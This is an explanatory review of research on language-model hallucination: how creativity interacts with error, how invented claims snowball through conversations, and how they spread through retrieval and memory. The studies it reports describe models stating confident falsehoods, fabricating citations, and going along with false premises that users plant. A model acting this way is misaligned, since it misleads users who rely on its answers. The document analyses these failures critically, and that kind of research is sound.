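Convergent creativity hardly changed. If the same tendency produced both errors and ideas, all three methods should have reduced creativity, but Chain of Verification increased it. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that questioning a draft leads the model to consider more alternatives. DoLa may reduce variety because it subtracts the early layers, whose activity best predicted creative output.

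The measures are crude. For programs, divergent creativity meant using techniques that did not appear in about 30 human solutions. For stories, it meant avoiding repeated sequences of words, which a dull story can also do. Neither task measured factual errors, so the results don't show how accuracy changed as each method raised or lowered variety. The archive test, in which more random sampling reduced accuracy only slightly, suggests that variety and error can change independently, though it covered only one kind of task.

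### Can training keep invention and assertion apart?

Ardoin and colleagues give the example of Zahir Mansour, a made-up name. Someone who asks for a story about a pianist with that name wants the model to invent a life for him, while someone who asks who Zahir Mansour is wants to hear that the model doesn't know. The model could invent the same biography in both cases, but it would be a confabulation only in the second. Similarly, Kalai and colleagues describe the goal of further training as a model that does not state confident falsehoods unless the user has asked for something like fiction.

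None of the theorems rules out such a model. The steering experiments show that researchers can reduce invented answers to factual questions while leaving most correct answers alone, and Banerjee's results show that at least one method for reducing hallucination can go with more varied output. But these experiments changed mostly small models while they were running, and the steering tests did not measure storytelling. They are good evidence that the two behaviours can be separated, but weak evidence about how far training can do this in the best current models.

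Researchers could test this directly by training one model with the *t*/(1 − *t*) penalty on factual questions and an otherwise identical model without it. They would count each model's false answers and the right answers it withheld, then have readers rate stories by both models without knowing which model wrote which. Historical fiction would be an especially hard case, because the model has to invent a character's conversations while getting the date of the battle right. If the penalised model wrote duller stories even after practice at telling factual requests from creative ones, that would support Sui and colleagues' concern.

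## How does an invented claim spread through a conversation?

An invented claim spreads because it stays in the context, which the model reads again before writing each later answer. Training teaches the model to write text that fits what came before. This usually helps accuracy, because a reply that contradicts a true statement is likely to be false. But if the earlier statement is false, the same training may lead the model to support the mistake instead of correcting it.

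Snowballing means that an early false statement causes later ones that the model would not otherwise make. It is hard to test whether the model would have made the later ones anyway, because a model that knows little about a subject could easily make three independent mistakes about it in a row.

### Defending a wrong first word

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) tested this within a single answer in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions: whether a number was prime, whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and whether a series of flights connected two cities. Most people would need several steps to work these out, but both models began with "yes" or "no" more than 95% of the time and then explained their answer.

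GPT-4, for example, said that 9,677 was not prime because it equals 13 × 745, which is actually 9,685. When the researchers asked separately about 13, GPT-4 indicated that it was not a factor of 9,677, so the model had the knowledge to reject the factorisation. But once it had written that the number was not prime, the obvious next step was to give factors, and 9,677 is prime, so it has none except 1 and itself.

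Zhang and colleagues took the false claims from the models' explanations and asked about each in a new conversation, without the original answer in the context. ChatGPT recognised 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 recognised 87%. These figures may be somewhat too high, because the claims were all false and the right reply was usually "no". A model biased towards "no" would have seemed to recognise its errors. Including some true claims would have shown how much this bias raised the figures.

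The models' overall accuracy, 40% for ChatGPT and 17% for GPT-4, is even harder to interpret. Every number in the prime set was prime, and the correct answer to every senator and flight question was "no". A model that tended to answer "not prime" to the first set and "yes" to the other two would score very low regardless of its ability.

Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question made the models reason before answering. They then got all the senator questions right, at least 90% of the prime questions and at least 70% of the flight questions. However, about 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained a snowballed error, because an early mistake in the reasoning affected later steps. Many newer models reason before they answer, which should make the original problem less common, but a long chain of reasoning also has more steps that an early mistake can affect.

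### Longer conversations with cited sources

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) measured hallucination over three-turn conversations. It used 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. After each of the first two answers, another language model, playing the user, wrote a natural follow-up question. The model under test had to cite a source for every factual claim, except in programming.

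A third model acted as judge. It picked out individual claims, searched the web for the cited sources, and read their full text, including PDFs. A claim counted as a hallucination if the reference was wrong or the source did not support the claim. In one example, a model cited a real paper about a test called SimpleQA and said the test covers "time-sensitive knowledge", but the paper says the test's answers should not change over time.

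For programming, the judge looked at whole responses and marked any that installed, imported or called something that does not exist. To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used only 100 questions from each of the other subjects and up to five claims from each answer. The table shows, for some of the strongest models, the percentage of claims (or of responses, for programming) that contained a hallucination.

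| Model | Legal | Research | Medical | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with web search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0 | 84.1 | 85.9 | 31.7 | 61.9 |

These rates are high partly because the questions are hard and the marking is strict. Under the judge's instructions for legal claims, for instance, a reference fails if any detail is wrong, such as the year, and a description fails if the source only partly supports it. A true statement with a faulty citation therefore counts as a hallucination, so 60% does not mean that 60% of the claims were false. The judge also makes mistakes. On about 120 claims that two postgraduates had checked by hand, it agreed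 with them on 97.0% of references but only 87.9% of content.

All the models date from 2025, and newer ones have replaced them, so today's rates are probably lower. GPT-5.2 averaged 58.8% without reasoning, compared with 71.8% for GPT-5, which came out four months earlier.

More reasoning did not reliably lower the rate. GPT-5.2's rate on legal questions was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% with a little, 33.5% with a medium amount and 25.7% with a lot. Opus 4.5 stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting. Fan and colleagues point out that models tend to write longer answers with more references when they reason more, which gives them more chances to be wrong.

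### What web search fixes

Search was much better at fixing references than at making models report them correctly. The table below covers research questions. The first two columns of figures come from Fan and colleagues, and the last, calculated from their results, shows what share of the claims with a sound reference were unsupported.

| Model | Reference missing or wrong | Content not supported | Not supported despite a sound reference |
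|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | about 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% | about 24% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% | about 66% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with web search | 6.4% | 51.6% | about 49% |

With search, both models nearly always cited real sources, but GPT-5.2-thinking misreported about half of the sources it identified correctly. Fan and colleagues suggest this is because many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from search results. Claude cited more encyclopedic pages and fewer research papers than GPT, so it may have scored better partly because it chose sources that are easier to read.

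Search didn't help everywhere, and it slightly raised the rate for GPT-5.2-thinking on legal questions and for Opus 4.5 on programming. It can also bring in false claims from outside the conversation, including ones that another model wrote.

### Do early errors cause later ones?

In the legal, research and medical conversations, hallucination rates rose from turn to turn. Fan and colleagues think this happens because models build on their own earlier mistakes. As evidence, they counted how many wrong references from a model's first answer to a research question reappeared in later answers.

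| Model | Wrong references in first answer | Repeated later | Share repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 166 | 34 | 20.5% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 152 | 19 | 12.5% |
| GPT-5-thinking | 223 | 21 | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 331 | 21 | 6.3% |
| GPT-5 | 299 | 16 | 5.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 256 | 10 | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 433 | 16 | 3.7% |

Across the seven models, 137 of 1,860 wrong references (about 7%) were repeated later. Some of these might have appeared again even without the earlier mention, because a model may invent the same reference whenever it is asked about the same topic. Direct repetition therefore looks too rare to explain most of the later errors. A false claim can still do harm without being repeated word for word, for example by leading the model to describe a line of research that does not exist, but counting references would not detect this.

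The later questions may also have been harder. Follow-up questions tend to require more detail, and these models do worst on details. The falling rate over programming conversations supports this explanation. Fan and colleagues say that programming conversations usually start with a broad request to build something and narrow to fixing one function, which leaves less room for invention.

Researchers can infer little about the cause of a rising hallucination rate from the rise alone, even when snowballing is strong. Suppose a model hallucinates in 10% of its answers when the conversation contains no earlier hallucinations, and in 30% when it does. The expected rate is 10% in the first turn, 12% in the second and 13.8% in the third. An earlier hallucination triples the risk, but the overall rate rises by less than 4 points. Questions that got slightly harder each turn would produce the same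 pattern without snowballing. To tell the two causes apart, researchers have to keep the question the same and change the conversation history.

*KnowMT-Bench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 801 questions in finance, law and medicine. Each model answered each question first without any earlier conversation, and then at the end of a conversation of two to five turns in which it had written all the earlier answers itself. The researchers compared the final answers with a reference answer broken into separate facts. Their factual score combines how much of the answer the reference supports with how many of the reference's facts the answer includes. Their hallucination score does the same for contradictions.

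Most models got worse in conversation, though the two described here declined only slightly. Qwen-2.5-7B's factual score fell from 19.9 to 17.7 out of 100, and its hallucination score rose from 3.5 to 3.8. For the larger Qwen-2.5-32B, the factual score fell from 22.9 to 22.1 and the hallucination score rose from 2.8 to 3.1. The smaller model also became much wordier, using 544 tokens for each correct fact instead of 367. Longer conversations made answers wordier still, but had little effect on the factual score and no clear effect on hallucination, which suggests that conversation length alone is not the main problem.

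Chen, Huang and colleagues then took 85 questions that GPT-4o answered well when asked on their own, and changed only the turn before each question in the conversation history. The rewritten turn contained either correct but unrelated information, an unrelated error, or an error about the subject of the question. For a question about a tax deadline, these might be a true remark about tides, a false remark about tides and a false deadline. GPT-4o's answers became less factual and more often wrong from the first version to the third, and the related error did by far the most damage.

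This is good evidence that a false statement in the context can cause a false answer, because the final question was the same each time. It does not show how often this happens in ordinary use, since the researchers planted the errors. The comparison with GPT-4o's original answers also makes the conversations look a little worse than they should, because the researchers kept only questions on which the model made no contradictory claims the first time, and some of those clean results were probably luck. This problem does not affect the comparison among the three altered histories.

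In another test, the researchers took 100 finance questions and replaced Qwen-2.5-7B's earlier answers with ones that people had checked against evidence. The model then did better than it had in the original conversation, and better than when it answered the question with no earlier conversation. So a conversation can help when its contents are right, although some of the improvement may have come from useful facts in the checked answers rather than from having fewer errors.

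In natural conversations, the quality of the earlier answers correlated only moderately with the quality of the final one (0.36 for the factual score and 0.25 for hallucination). Part of that correlation must come from the subject, because a model that is weak on bond taxation will answer both early and late questions about it badly.

Fan and colleagues cite *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha and colleagues, 2025) for the same effect, which that paper calls self-conditioning. Sinha and colleagues gave models a long series of simple steps and varied the share of wrong answers in the history. Models made more errors when the history contained more of them. This happened even with larger models, but models that reasoned before answering largely avoided it. Chen, Huang and colleagues, however, found no consistent benefit from reasoning on their factual questions. A model can redo a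 sum from the original numbers, but it can't work out a deadline it never learned by reasoning for longer.

### When a correction does not work

A model may stick to its earlier answer even after the user points out an error in it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, call this contextual inertia. They studied it mainly in maths and programming problems, in conversations where the user either supplies the conditions of a problem a few at a time or states the whole problem with some wrong values and then corrects them one by one.

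GPT-4o rated how closely each final answer followed the reasoning of the answer before it. Most followed it closely, and this was about equally true of conversations that ended in right and wrong answers. The models seemed to reuse their earlier work whether or not it was sound.

The researchers then looked at the conversations that ended in a wrong answer, keeping only problems that the model solved more than 70% of the time when it got all the information in one message. They used GPT-4o to sort the failures by cause. It traced 70% to 90% of them to earlier responses and the rest to a new mistake in the last turn.

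That range includes cases where earlier responses were apparently correct but became misleading once new information arrived, so it is not the share of failures caused by false statements. It also depends on GPT-4o's assessment of what went wrong. A more direct test would be to delete the model's earlier answers, keep the user's messages and rerun the last turn. If the model then solved the problem, its earlier answers must have contributed to the failure.

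Chen, Zhang and colleagues developed a training method to reduce the inertia. It uses the fact that a model often does better when it gets everything at once:

1. Collect conversations in which the model does worse than it would with all the information in a single message.
2. Have the model write several possible final answers to each conversation.
3. Give an answer 1 point if it is correct and 0 if it is not.
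4. Add a smaller bonus that depends on how likely the original model would have been to write that answer if it had received all the information in one message.
5. Adjust the model so that answers with above-average scores become more likely.

The bonus in step 4 is based on the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens:

*R*ₛ = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

If an answer has four tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, its *R*ₛ is 0.9. If one token is instead an outdated number that the original model would write with a probability of 0.01 after reading the corrected problem, *R*ₛ drops to about 0.29. The researchers divide *R*ₛ by the number of answers in the group so that it never outweighs the point for a correct answer.

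The table shows average scores on maths and programming problems given in pieces and on maths problems with corrections. A perfect score is 1. "Ordinary reinforcement learning" is the same kind of training without the bonus.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.439 | 0.520 | 0.572 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.540 | 0.659 | 0.676 |
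| Qwen3-4B | 0.652 | 0.731 | 0.784 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.398 | 0.473 | 0.498 |

Most of the improvement came simply from training on multi-turn conversations, and the bonus added 2 to 5 points. For Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary training did slightly better on problems with corrections (0.836 against 0.822). The models trained only on maths but also improved at programming. After training, they still followed good earlier reasoning closely but relied less on bad reasoning, as intended.

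These models are all small, and the method can only bring out an ability that a model already has. It would do little for a question such as when Adam Kalai's birthday is. A model that doesn't know the date will invent one even when asked the question on its own, so the bonus would reward it for inventing a date in conversation too.

### When the user builds on a false claim

Users can also introduce a false claim, or keep one going by asking about it. Suppose a chatbot invents a court case and the user replies, "What did the dissenting judge say?" The user is assuming that the case exists and had a dissent. The model must then either reject both its earlier answer and the user's assumption, or invent the judge's opinion. Something like this could have happened in HalluHard, because the simulated user based each follow-up on the conversation so far, including any invented parts.

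Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *MM-Snowball*, tested how models respond to a false premise planted in a conversation about a real photograph. They wrote 4,992 dialogues of six turns and used 2,000 of them to test 11 models. If the photograph showed a red bicycle against a wall, for example, the user would ask what is in the picture in the first turn and about finer details in the second. In the third, the user would ask why the dog beside the bicycle is running, although there is no dog. The user would refer to the dog only as "it" in the fourth turn, and in the fifth would ask the model to draw a conclusion from its running. In the last turn, the user would tell the model to look closely at the image again. GPT-5 marked the answers, and its marks agreed well with those of three human experts.

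The table shows the percentage of correct answers in each turn. For the third turn, a correct answer means rejecting the false premise.

| Model | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Turn 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed-1.6 | 66 | 38 | 69 | 64 | 63 | 78 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 65 | 37 | 61 | 59 | 65 | 76 |
| GPT-5 | 68 | 39 | 47 | 52 | 49 | 78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62 | 35 | 51 | 24 | 11 | 74 |
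| Qwen3-VL-32B | 60 | 33 | 57 | 27 | 9 | 69 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51 | 27 | 33 | 9 | 3 | 47 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected the false premise about half the time when it first appeared, but answered only 11% of questions correctly two turns later. Rejecting a falsehood once evidently doesn't stop a model from accepting it later if the user carries on as though it were true. The best model, Seed-1.6, answered correctly on all of turns 3, 4 and 5 in 41.7% of dialogues, and GPT-5 did so in 23.3%.

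Jiang and colleagues argue that the text of the conversation gradually crowds out the image. The recovery in the last turn shows that the models could still use the image, but the questions differ in kind from turn to turn, so the scores are not strictly comparable. Accuracy fell by 20 to 30 points between the first two turns, before anyone had introduced a falsehood, probably largely because the second question was harder. Most models also scored higher in the last turn than in the first, which suggests that the last question was easier or that the instruction to look again revealed that something was wrong. Asking the same questions without the false premise would show how much the premise lowered accuracy.

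The researchers also proposed a remedy that needs no further training. When the model is uncertain, the software feeds the image back into the model's middle layers. It also compares the model's predictions with and without the conversation history and adjusts the output where they conflict. The gains are tiny. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, accuracy in the fifth turn rose from 3.15% to 3.50%, and the number of dialogues with turns 3 to 5 all correct rose from three to six out of 2,000 (0.15% to 0.30%).

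How well models resist a false premise also depends on its subject. Fan and colleagues asked short questions about artworks and research papers, some real but obscure and others made up. Models were more likely to decline questions about the made-up items and to guess about the obscure ones. The researchers suggest that an obscure item leaves just enough trace in the training data to prompt a guess. Models may therefore be more likely to accept a user's mistake about a real but obscure paper than one about a paper that does not exist.

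### Getting an error out of the context

If a user suspects an error, the simplest remedy is to remove it by opening a new conversation and giving the corrected facts in one message. The models that Zhang and colleagues tested could identify many of their own false claims in a new conversation, and those that Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested did better when all the information was in one message. This remedy works less well if the model hasn't learned the answer.

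Software can also clean up the conversation history. Chen, Huang and colleagues compared several ways of doing this with Qwen-2.5-32B. Higher factual scores and lower hallucination scores are better.

| What the model did | Factual score | Hallucination score |
|---|---|---|
| Answered the question on its own | 22.9 | 2.8 |
| Answered at the end of a conversation | 22.1 | 3.1 |
| Followed an instruction to rely mainly on its own knowledge | 21.9 | 3.1 |
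| Summarised the conversation first | 24.1 | 3.3 |
| Selected the useful parts of the conversation first | 24.1 | 3.2 |
| Reviewed and revised its answer | 19.8 | 2.9 |

Summarising and selecting made the answers more complete and accurate overall but, unsurprisingly, did not reduce contradictions, since the same model had made the errors and chosen what to keep. Revising the answer reduced contradictions slightly but also removed a lot of correct information.

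Retrieving documents helped far more. With the smaller Qwen-2.5-7B, it raised the factual score at the end of a conversation from 17.7 to about 40 and cut the hallucination score from 3.8 to 2.3. Retrieving at every turn brought small further improvements, to 41.0 and 2.0. Results were worse when the software searched with the whole conversation instead of just the latest question. Chen, Huang and colleagues think the extra text adds noise to the search. If that text includes a false claim, the software may also search for documents that match the claim.

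Some chatbots have a memory feature that saves notes from one conversation and adds them to the context of later ones. A false claim in those notes could outlast the conversation that produced it, as it can when one program passes its text to another, so starting a new conversation would not remove the error. HalluHard, KnowMT-Bench and MM-Snowball each follow a single conversation, so they don't measure how often this happens. Researchers could adapt the altered-history test by planting a false claim in the saved notes and asking a related question in a later session. Anyone who opens a new conversation to escape an error should also check the saved notes.

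## How does an invented claim spread through retrieval?

If someone saves an invented claim where a retrieval system will find it, a model can later cite the saved text as a source when answering people who never saw the original conversation. In experiments on this feedback loop, machine-written text quickly comes to dominate the search results, and answers become more similar. The evidence that false answers become more common is much weaker.

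### Following one sentence round the loop

Suppose an engineer asks a chatbot how often to replace the seal on a pump. The pump's manual gives no interval, so the chatbot invents one and tells the engineer to replace the seal every 18 months. Several things have to happen before this claim can mislead anyone else.

1. The model writes the sentence. Declining to answer would stop it here, but as the HalluHard test found, even models with web search often make unsupported claims.
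2. The engineer pastes the answer into the company's wiki. Comparing it with the manual first would stop it, but people often miss errors. Garetto, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Information Retrieval in the Age of Generative AI*, cite a study in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions contained incorrect information, which users overlooked 39% of the time.
3. Software splits the wiki page into chunks and indexes them without testing whether they are true, so the sentence gets through unless the company has added a filter.
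4. A colleague asks about the pump, and the chunk has to rank among the closest few. A page from the manufacturer might push it out. But the model invented the interval because it lacked one, and if no source gives the interval, no such page exists.
5. The model reads the chunk and may cite it. A conflicting source in the context might lead the model to leave the claim out.
6. The colleague copies the interval into a maintenance guide and saves that too. The wiki now holds two documents that agree, and the next search may return both.

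Researchers have measured the ranking and citing steps fairly well, but they know much less about how often people save or republish an answer, especially inside companies. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) used GPTZero, an AI-writing detector, to check the public web pages that ChatGPT cited for about a thousand questions. It classified 38.9% of the pages as wholly or partly AI-generated in January 2026, and 42.7% in June. This shows that ChatGPT cites many machine-written pages, but not how many of them contain anything invented.

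A software agent can store an invented claim and later retrieve it without a person's involvement. *SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems in which a model decides when to search, describes agents that store past work as embeddings and retrieve it later, much as RAG retrieves documents. If an agent noted the 18-month figure while planning one repair, it could retrieve that note while planning the next. The survey lists compounding hallucination among the risks of such systems.

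### Do search systems favour machine-written text?

Researchers began to study parts of this loop soon after ChatGPT appeared. In *On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models*, Pan and colleagues (2023) examined how false machine-written text affects systems that answer questions from a collection of documents. In *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023) asked whether machine-written text has an advantage in retrieval rankings.

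Dai and colleagues had Llama 2, an open model from Meta, rewrite 5,183 scientific abstracts, with no instructions beyond rewriting the text. Human judges compared 50 pairs and found both versions equally relevant to the query every time, so any consistent gap in ranking should come from style rather than content. They then mixed the originals with the rewrites and ran 300 searches. The table shows how often a relevant original and a relevant rewrite ranked first.

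| Search method | Human original first | Machine rewrite first |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 26.7% | 21.0% |
| Contriever | 24.0% | 31.0% |
| ANCE | 15.3% | 24.7% |
| BM25, then monoT5 | 19.7% | 39.7% |

BM25 is an older method that scores a document by the words it shares with the query. Contriever and ANCE are neural retrievers, which compare embeddings. MonoT5 is a re-ranker, a slower model that reorders the best candidates from an earlier search. In this test, it ranked the rewrite first twice as often as the original. Dai and colleagues called this preference "source bias". They found a similar pattern in 109,739 Wikipedia passages and when ChatGPT rewrote the abstracts, though in the ChatGPT test BM25 ranked originals and rewrites first equally often.

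They suspected that neural retrievers process machine-written text more easily because it has low perplexity, meaning that a language model can predict its words well. *Perplexity Trap* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) developed this explanation further.

Later work confirms the preference in some retrievers but not all. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, reproduced the result but noticed that all four neural retrievers in the original study had been trained on MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries with the relevant passages marked. Before that training, Contriever put a relevant original first in 27.7% of searches and a rewrite first in 22.7%, but the training reversed this preference.

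In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested 13 retrievers on 14 collections. The five retrievers trained mainly on passages marked for relevance favoured machine-written text on every collection, although nine of the 70 differences were not statistically significant. Results were mixed for five general-purpose embedding models, the kind that many RAG systems use. GTE favoured machine-written text on 13 collections, while BCE favoured human text on 12.

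Huang and colleagues think retrievers favour machine-written passages because of their training data. The passages that people marked as relevant tend to be more fluent than the rest of the collection, so a retriever can learn to give fluent passages higher scores. Machine-written passages also tend to be more fluent than human ones, so they benefit too. But perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model, seems to explain little of this preference. In Huang and colleagues' data, its correlation with a passage's score was only about −0.02 to −0.03. Xion and Nejdl compared each original with its rewrite and found that the more predictable version got the higher score about half the time.

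Source bias could help the invented pump interval outrank a human-written page, but it would help a true claim written in the same style just as much.

### The spiral of silence

Chen, He and colleagues (2024) simulated the whole loop in *Spiral of Silence*. They took 200 questions from each of four collections and had five language models, including GPT-3.5, answer each one. They then added the answers to the documents being searched, searched again, had the models answer from the new results, and repeated this for ten rounds.

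After the first round, each question had only five machine-written documents, but they filled more than 80% of the top five places for BGE, a neural retriever. For BM25, the share ranged from 20% to 58%. After ten rounds, human text made up less than 10% of the top 50 results.

The takeover is not very surprising, because the models wrote each document to answer one particular question, so it closely matches a search for that question. HyDE uses the same effect but discards its invented passages, whereas the simulation kept the models' documents in the collection. If each of the five models adds one document per question per round, ten rounds add about 50 documents per question, enough to fill all 50 places. The simulation added no new human text and removed nothing.

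Retrieval got worse. On one collection, the share of questions with a correct answer in the top five results fell by 21.4% between the first round and the last. Yet the models answered about as many questions correctly as before.

Chen and colleagues explain this by looking separately at the questions the models got right and wrong. Early on, the search results for a wrongly answered question often still included a document with the right answer. By the tenth round they almost never did, because the models' own wrong answers had pushed it down, and this made existing errors much harder to correct. For questions the models got right, nearly all the top results were correct. Few questions changed from wrong to right or back after the early rounds, so errors rarely spread to new questions.

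### Why accuracy can hold while the sources change

Researchers at NAVER, a Korean internet company that runs a search engine, tested the same idea with newer models and real web pages in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (Yu, Kim and Kim, 2026). They used Google to fetch ten web documents for each of 1,000 questions from MS MARCO. They then added synthetic documents one at a time, up to 20 per question, which raised the synthetic share of the pool from zero to 67%.

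They did this twice, with different kinds of document. For one pool, the small model GPT-5-nano imitated a content farm, a site that mass-produces pages to attract search traffic. It merged random selections of the original pages into new articles and included distinctive keywords from those pages. For the other pool, the model wrote clickbait without seeing the originals, then replaced facts in it with plausible wrong ones. The table shows the results once the pool was 67% synthetic. The "model" ranker is GPT-5-nano, which also wrote the answers.

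| Documents added | Ranker | Synthetic share of top ten | Synthetic share of citations | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | BM25 | 0% | 0% | 68.2% |
| Merged articles | BM25 | 81.0% | 87.0% | 67.7% |
| Falsified articles | BM25 | 19.0% | 0.5% | 65.6% |
| None | Model | 0% | 0% | 68.4% |
| Merged articles | Model | 80.0% | 81.7% | 70.2% |
| Falsified articles | Model | 0.1% | 0.0% | 67.9% |

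With the merged articles, synthetic text supplied most of the evidence, but accuracy hardly changed, mainly because the articles were good. GPT-5-mini, a stronger model, judged 66.8% of them correct, compared with 51.7% of the original web pages. This may be because an article that merges several pages has more chances to include the right answer.

If BM25 chose at random among documents of each kind, about 64% of its top results would be correct by the end, up from 52% at the start. Yet accuracy with BM25 did not rise, probably because the articles only recombined what the ten original pages contained. When none of those pages had the answer, adding more articles could not supply it.

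Yu and colleagues consider this stability deceptive, because a company that tracked only accuracy would not notice that its system had stopped relying on human sources. Their worry about provenance is reasonable, but the merged articles are not evidence that falsehood spreads, because the synthetic pages in this experiment were more often right.

The falsified articles, which are closer to the pump example, made up 67% of the pool but only 19% of BM25's top results, after a peak of 24% halfway through. Yu and colleagues call this a critical vulnerability, and even one false page in ten could matter for a medical question, but random selection would have returned three to four times as many falsified articles as BM25 did.

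BM25 only matches words, so it cannot have ranked the false articles low for being false. They probably ranked low because the model wrote them without seeing the originals and without the keywords that helped the merged articles. The two pools therefore differ in style as well as truth. A fairer test would change only the answer in each merged article. BM25 would probably rank the altered articles nearly as high as the true versions, unless the changed words had matched the query.

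The answering model was a second barrier, since it cited almost none of the falsified articles even when BM25 retrieved them. Yu and colleagues don't establish why. The cause may be that the real pages contradicted those articles, or that the model could already answer the questions without retrieval. Neither would help with the pump, because its seal interval appears in no other document. The falsified articles were also not all wrong, as 38.4% still contained the right answer. With BM25, accuracy fell by 2.6 points, and on 1,000 questions some of that drop could be chance.

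### When a model reads its own answers

A self-authored reference is a retrieved document that the answering model wrote itself. Druck and Smith tested how such references affect answers. Both work for Graphite Growth, which has a tool for tracking prompts. They note that marketers target many of the questions they studied, so the company has a commercial interest in the subject.

Druck and Smith's 1,019 questions have no single right answer. Most ask for a comparison, such as the best restaurants in San Francisco, and the rest ask for advice, such as how to improve one's personal branding. They left out factual questions because answers to those ought to agree.

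Each simulation began with pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited for the question. The model answered ten times from those pages. It then expanded one or more of its answers into online articles, which joined the sources for the next round. The three versions of the simulation differed in how the articles joined:

- In Replace All, new articles replaced every source in every round, for ten rounds.
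- In Replace One, a new article replaced one original source per round, for 20 rounds.
- In Search, the originals stayed, the new articles joined them in a pool, and the software retrieved the ten best-matching chunks, for up to 30 rounds.

Druck and Smith counted a comparison question as collapsed when all ten answers named exactly the same things. For advice questions, they had GPT-5.2 judge whether pairs of answers were paraphrases, and required every sampled pair to match. By these measures, 1,216 of 1,528 simulations (79.6%) collapsed. As a control, they ran the procedure without adding self-authored articles, and the answers showed only their usual random variation.

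In answers to a question about the best Twitch streamers, xQc at first appeared half the time, and Ninja appeared often. After five rounds of Replace One, every answer included xQc and none included Ninja. When Druck and Smith repeated the simulation nine times, different streamers remained each time, so the outcome depended partly on chance.

A single article had a large effect. In Replace One, the share of comparison questions that had collapsed rose from about 3% to 22.8% after one article replaced one of the five to ten sources. Replacing all the sources at once raised it only to 28.7%. In that round, the model cited 38.9% of the self-authored articles, 9.4% of the other AI-generated pages, and 7.4% of the human-written ones.

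The articles had an advantage, since each was an expanded answer to the question the model was answering. Druck and Smith tried to allow for this by having GPT-5.2 rate every source. Among sources with top marks for directness, organisation and relevance, the model still cited 38.2% of its own articles and 13.3% of the originals. They suggest that models are biased towards their own writing, but they could not tell whether this was because of the style or because the articles gave an answer the model was already likely to give. They plan to have one model read another's articles, which would help to separate the two explanations.

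The simulations left out everything else people would publish in the meantime, and Druck and Smith do not claim that collapse is already happening on the real web. Some advice questions had also collapsed before any articles were added (about 30% in two of the runs), so the 79.6% slightly overstates the change.

Collapse here means that the answers lose variety. Druck and Smith did not measure whether the answers also became less true, and a list of restaurants that never changes can still be good.

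Their mechanism could still affect an invented detail. Suppose one of the ten first answers recommends a restaurant that does not exist. In Replace One, the software turns one randomly chosen answer into an article, so the invented restaurant has a one in ten chance of getting in at this first step. Druck and Smith found that rarely mentioned names usually disappear, but if this one did get in, later answers might repeat it every time.

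If every answer drew on the same article, the invented restaurant would appear in all of them. Farquhar and colleagues' detection method would also miss it, because the method depends on the answers varying, and consistent answers would look like a sign of knowledge.

### How this differs from model collapse

RAG collapse is named after model collapse, which happens when developers train new models on the output of earlier ones. Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that repeated training of this kind makes output less varied, until it no longer resembles the original data. Druck and Smith illustrate model collapse with a die. If someone rolls a fair die ten times, there is about a 16% chance that they never roll a 2. If they then make a new die that matches those ten rolls, it can never land on 2.

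Retrieval has a similar effect without changing the model's weights, so a claim can spread much faster, as soon as a search returns the new page. The effect should also be easier to reverse. Deleting the wiki page and its copies would remove the 18-month interval from later searches, while removing a claim from a trained model is much harder.

Keeping the original material may also help less in retrieval than in training. Garetto and colleagues cite work suggesting that model collapse does not occur if developers add machine-written text to the original training data instead of replacing that data. The Search simulation kept all the original pages, yet 77% of its first set of comparison questions ended in collapse. A model trains on the whole collection but answers from only the few chunks that a search returns, so an original page can remain in the collection without influencing the answer.

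### Copying against checking

Whether a false claim multiplies depends on how many new documents it produces before somebody corrects it. Suppose colleagues ask 20 questions a month about the pump, half of the searches return the wiki page, the model cites it in 40% of those answers, and one such answer in 20 becomes a new document. The page then produces

20 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.2 new documents a month

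If somebody corrects each page after three months, each will have produced 0.6 copies on average, and the claim will tend to die out. If correction takes a year, each will have produced 2.4, and the claim will tend to multiply. These figures are invented, and the growth could not continue forever, because the copies would compete for the same places in the search results. But the example shows that halving the time to correction reduces the number of copies per page as much as halving the citation rate.

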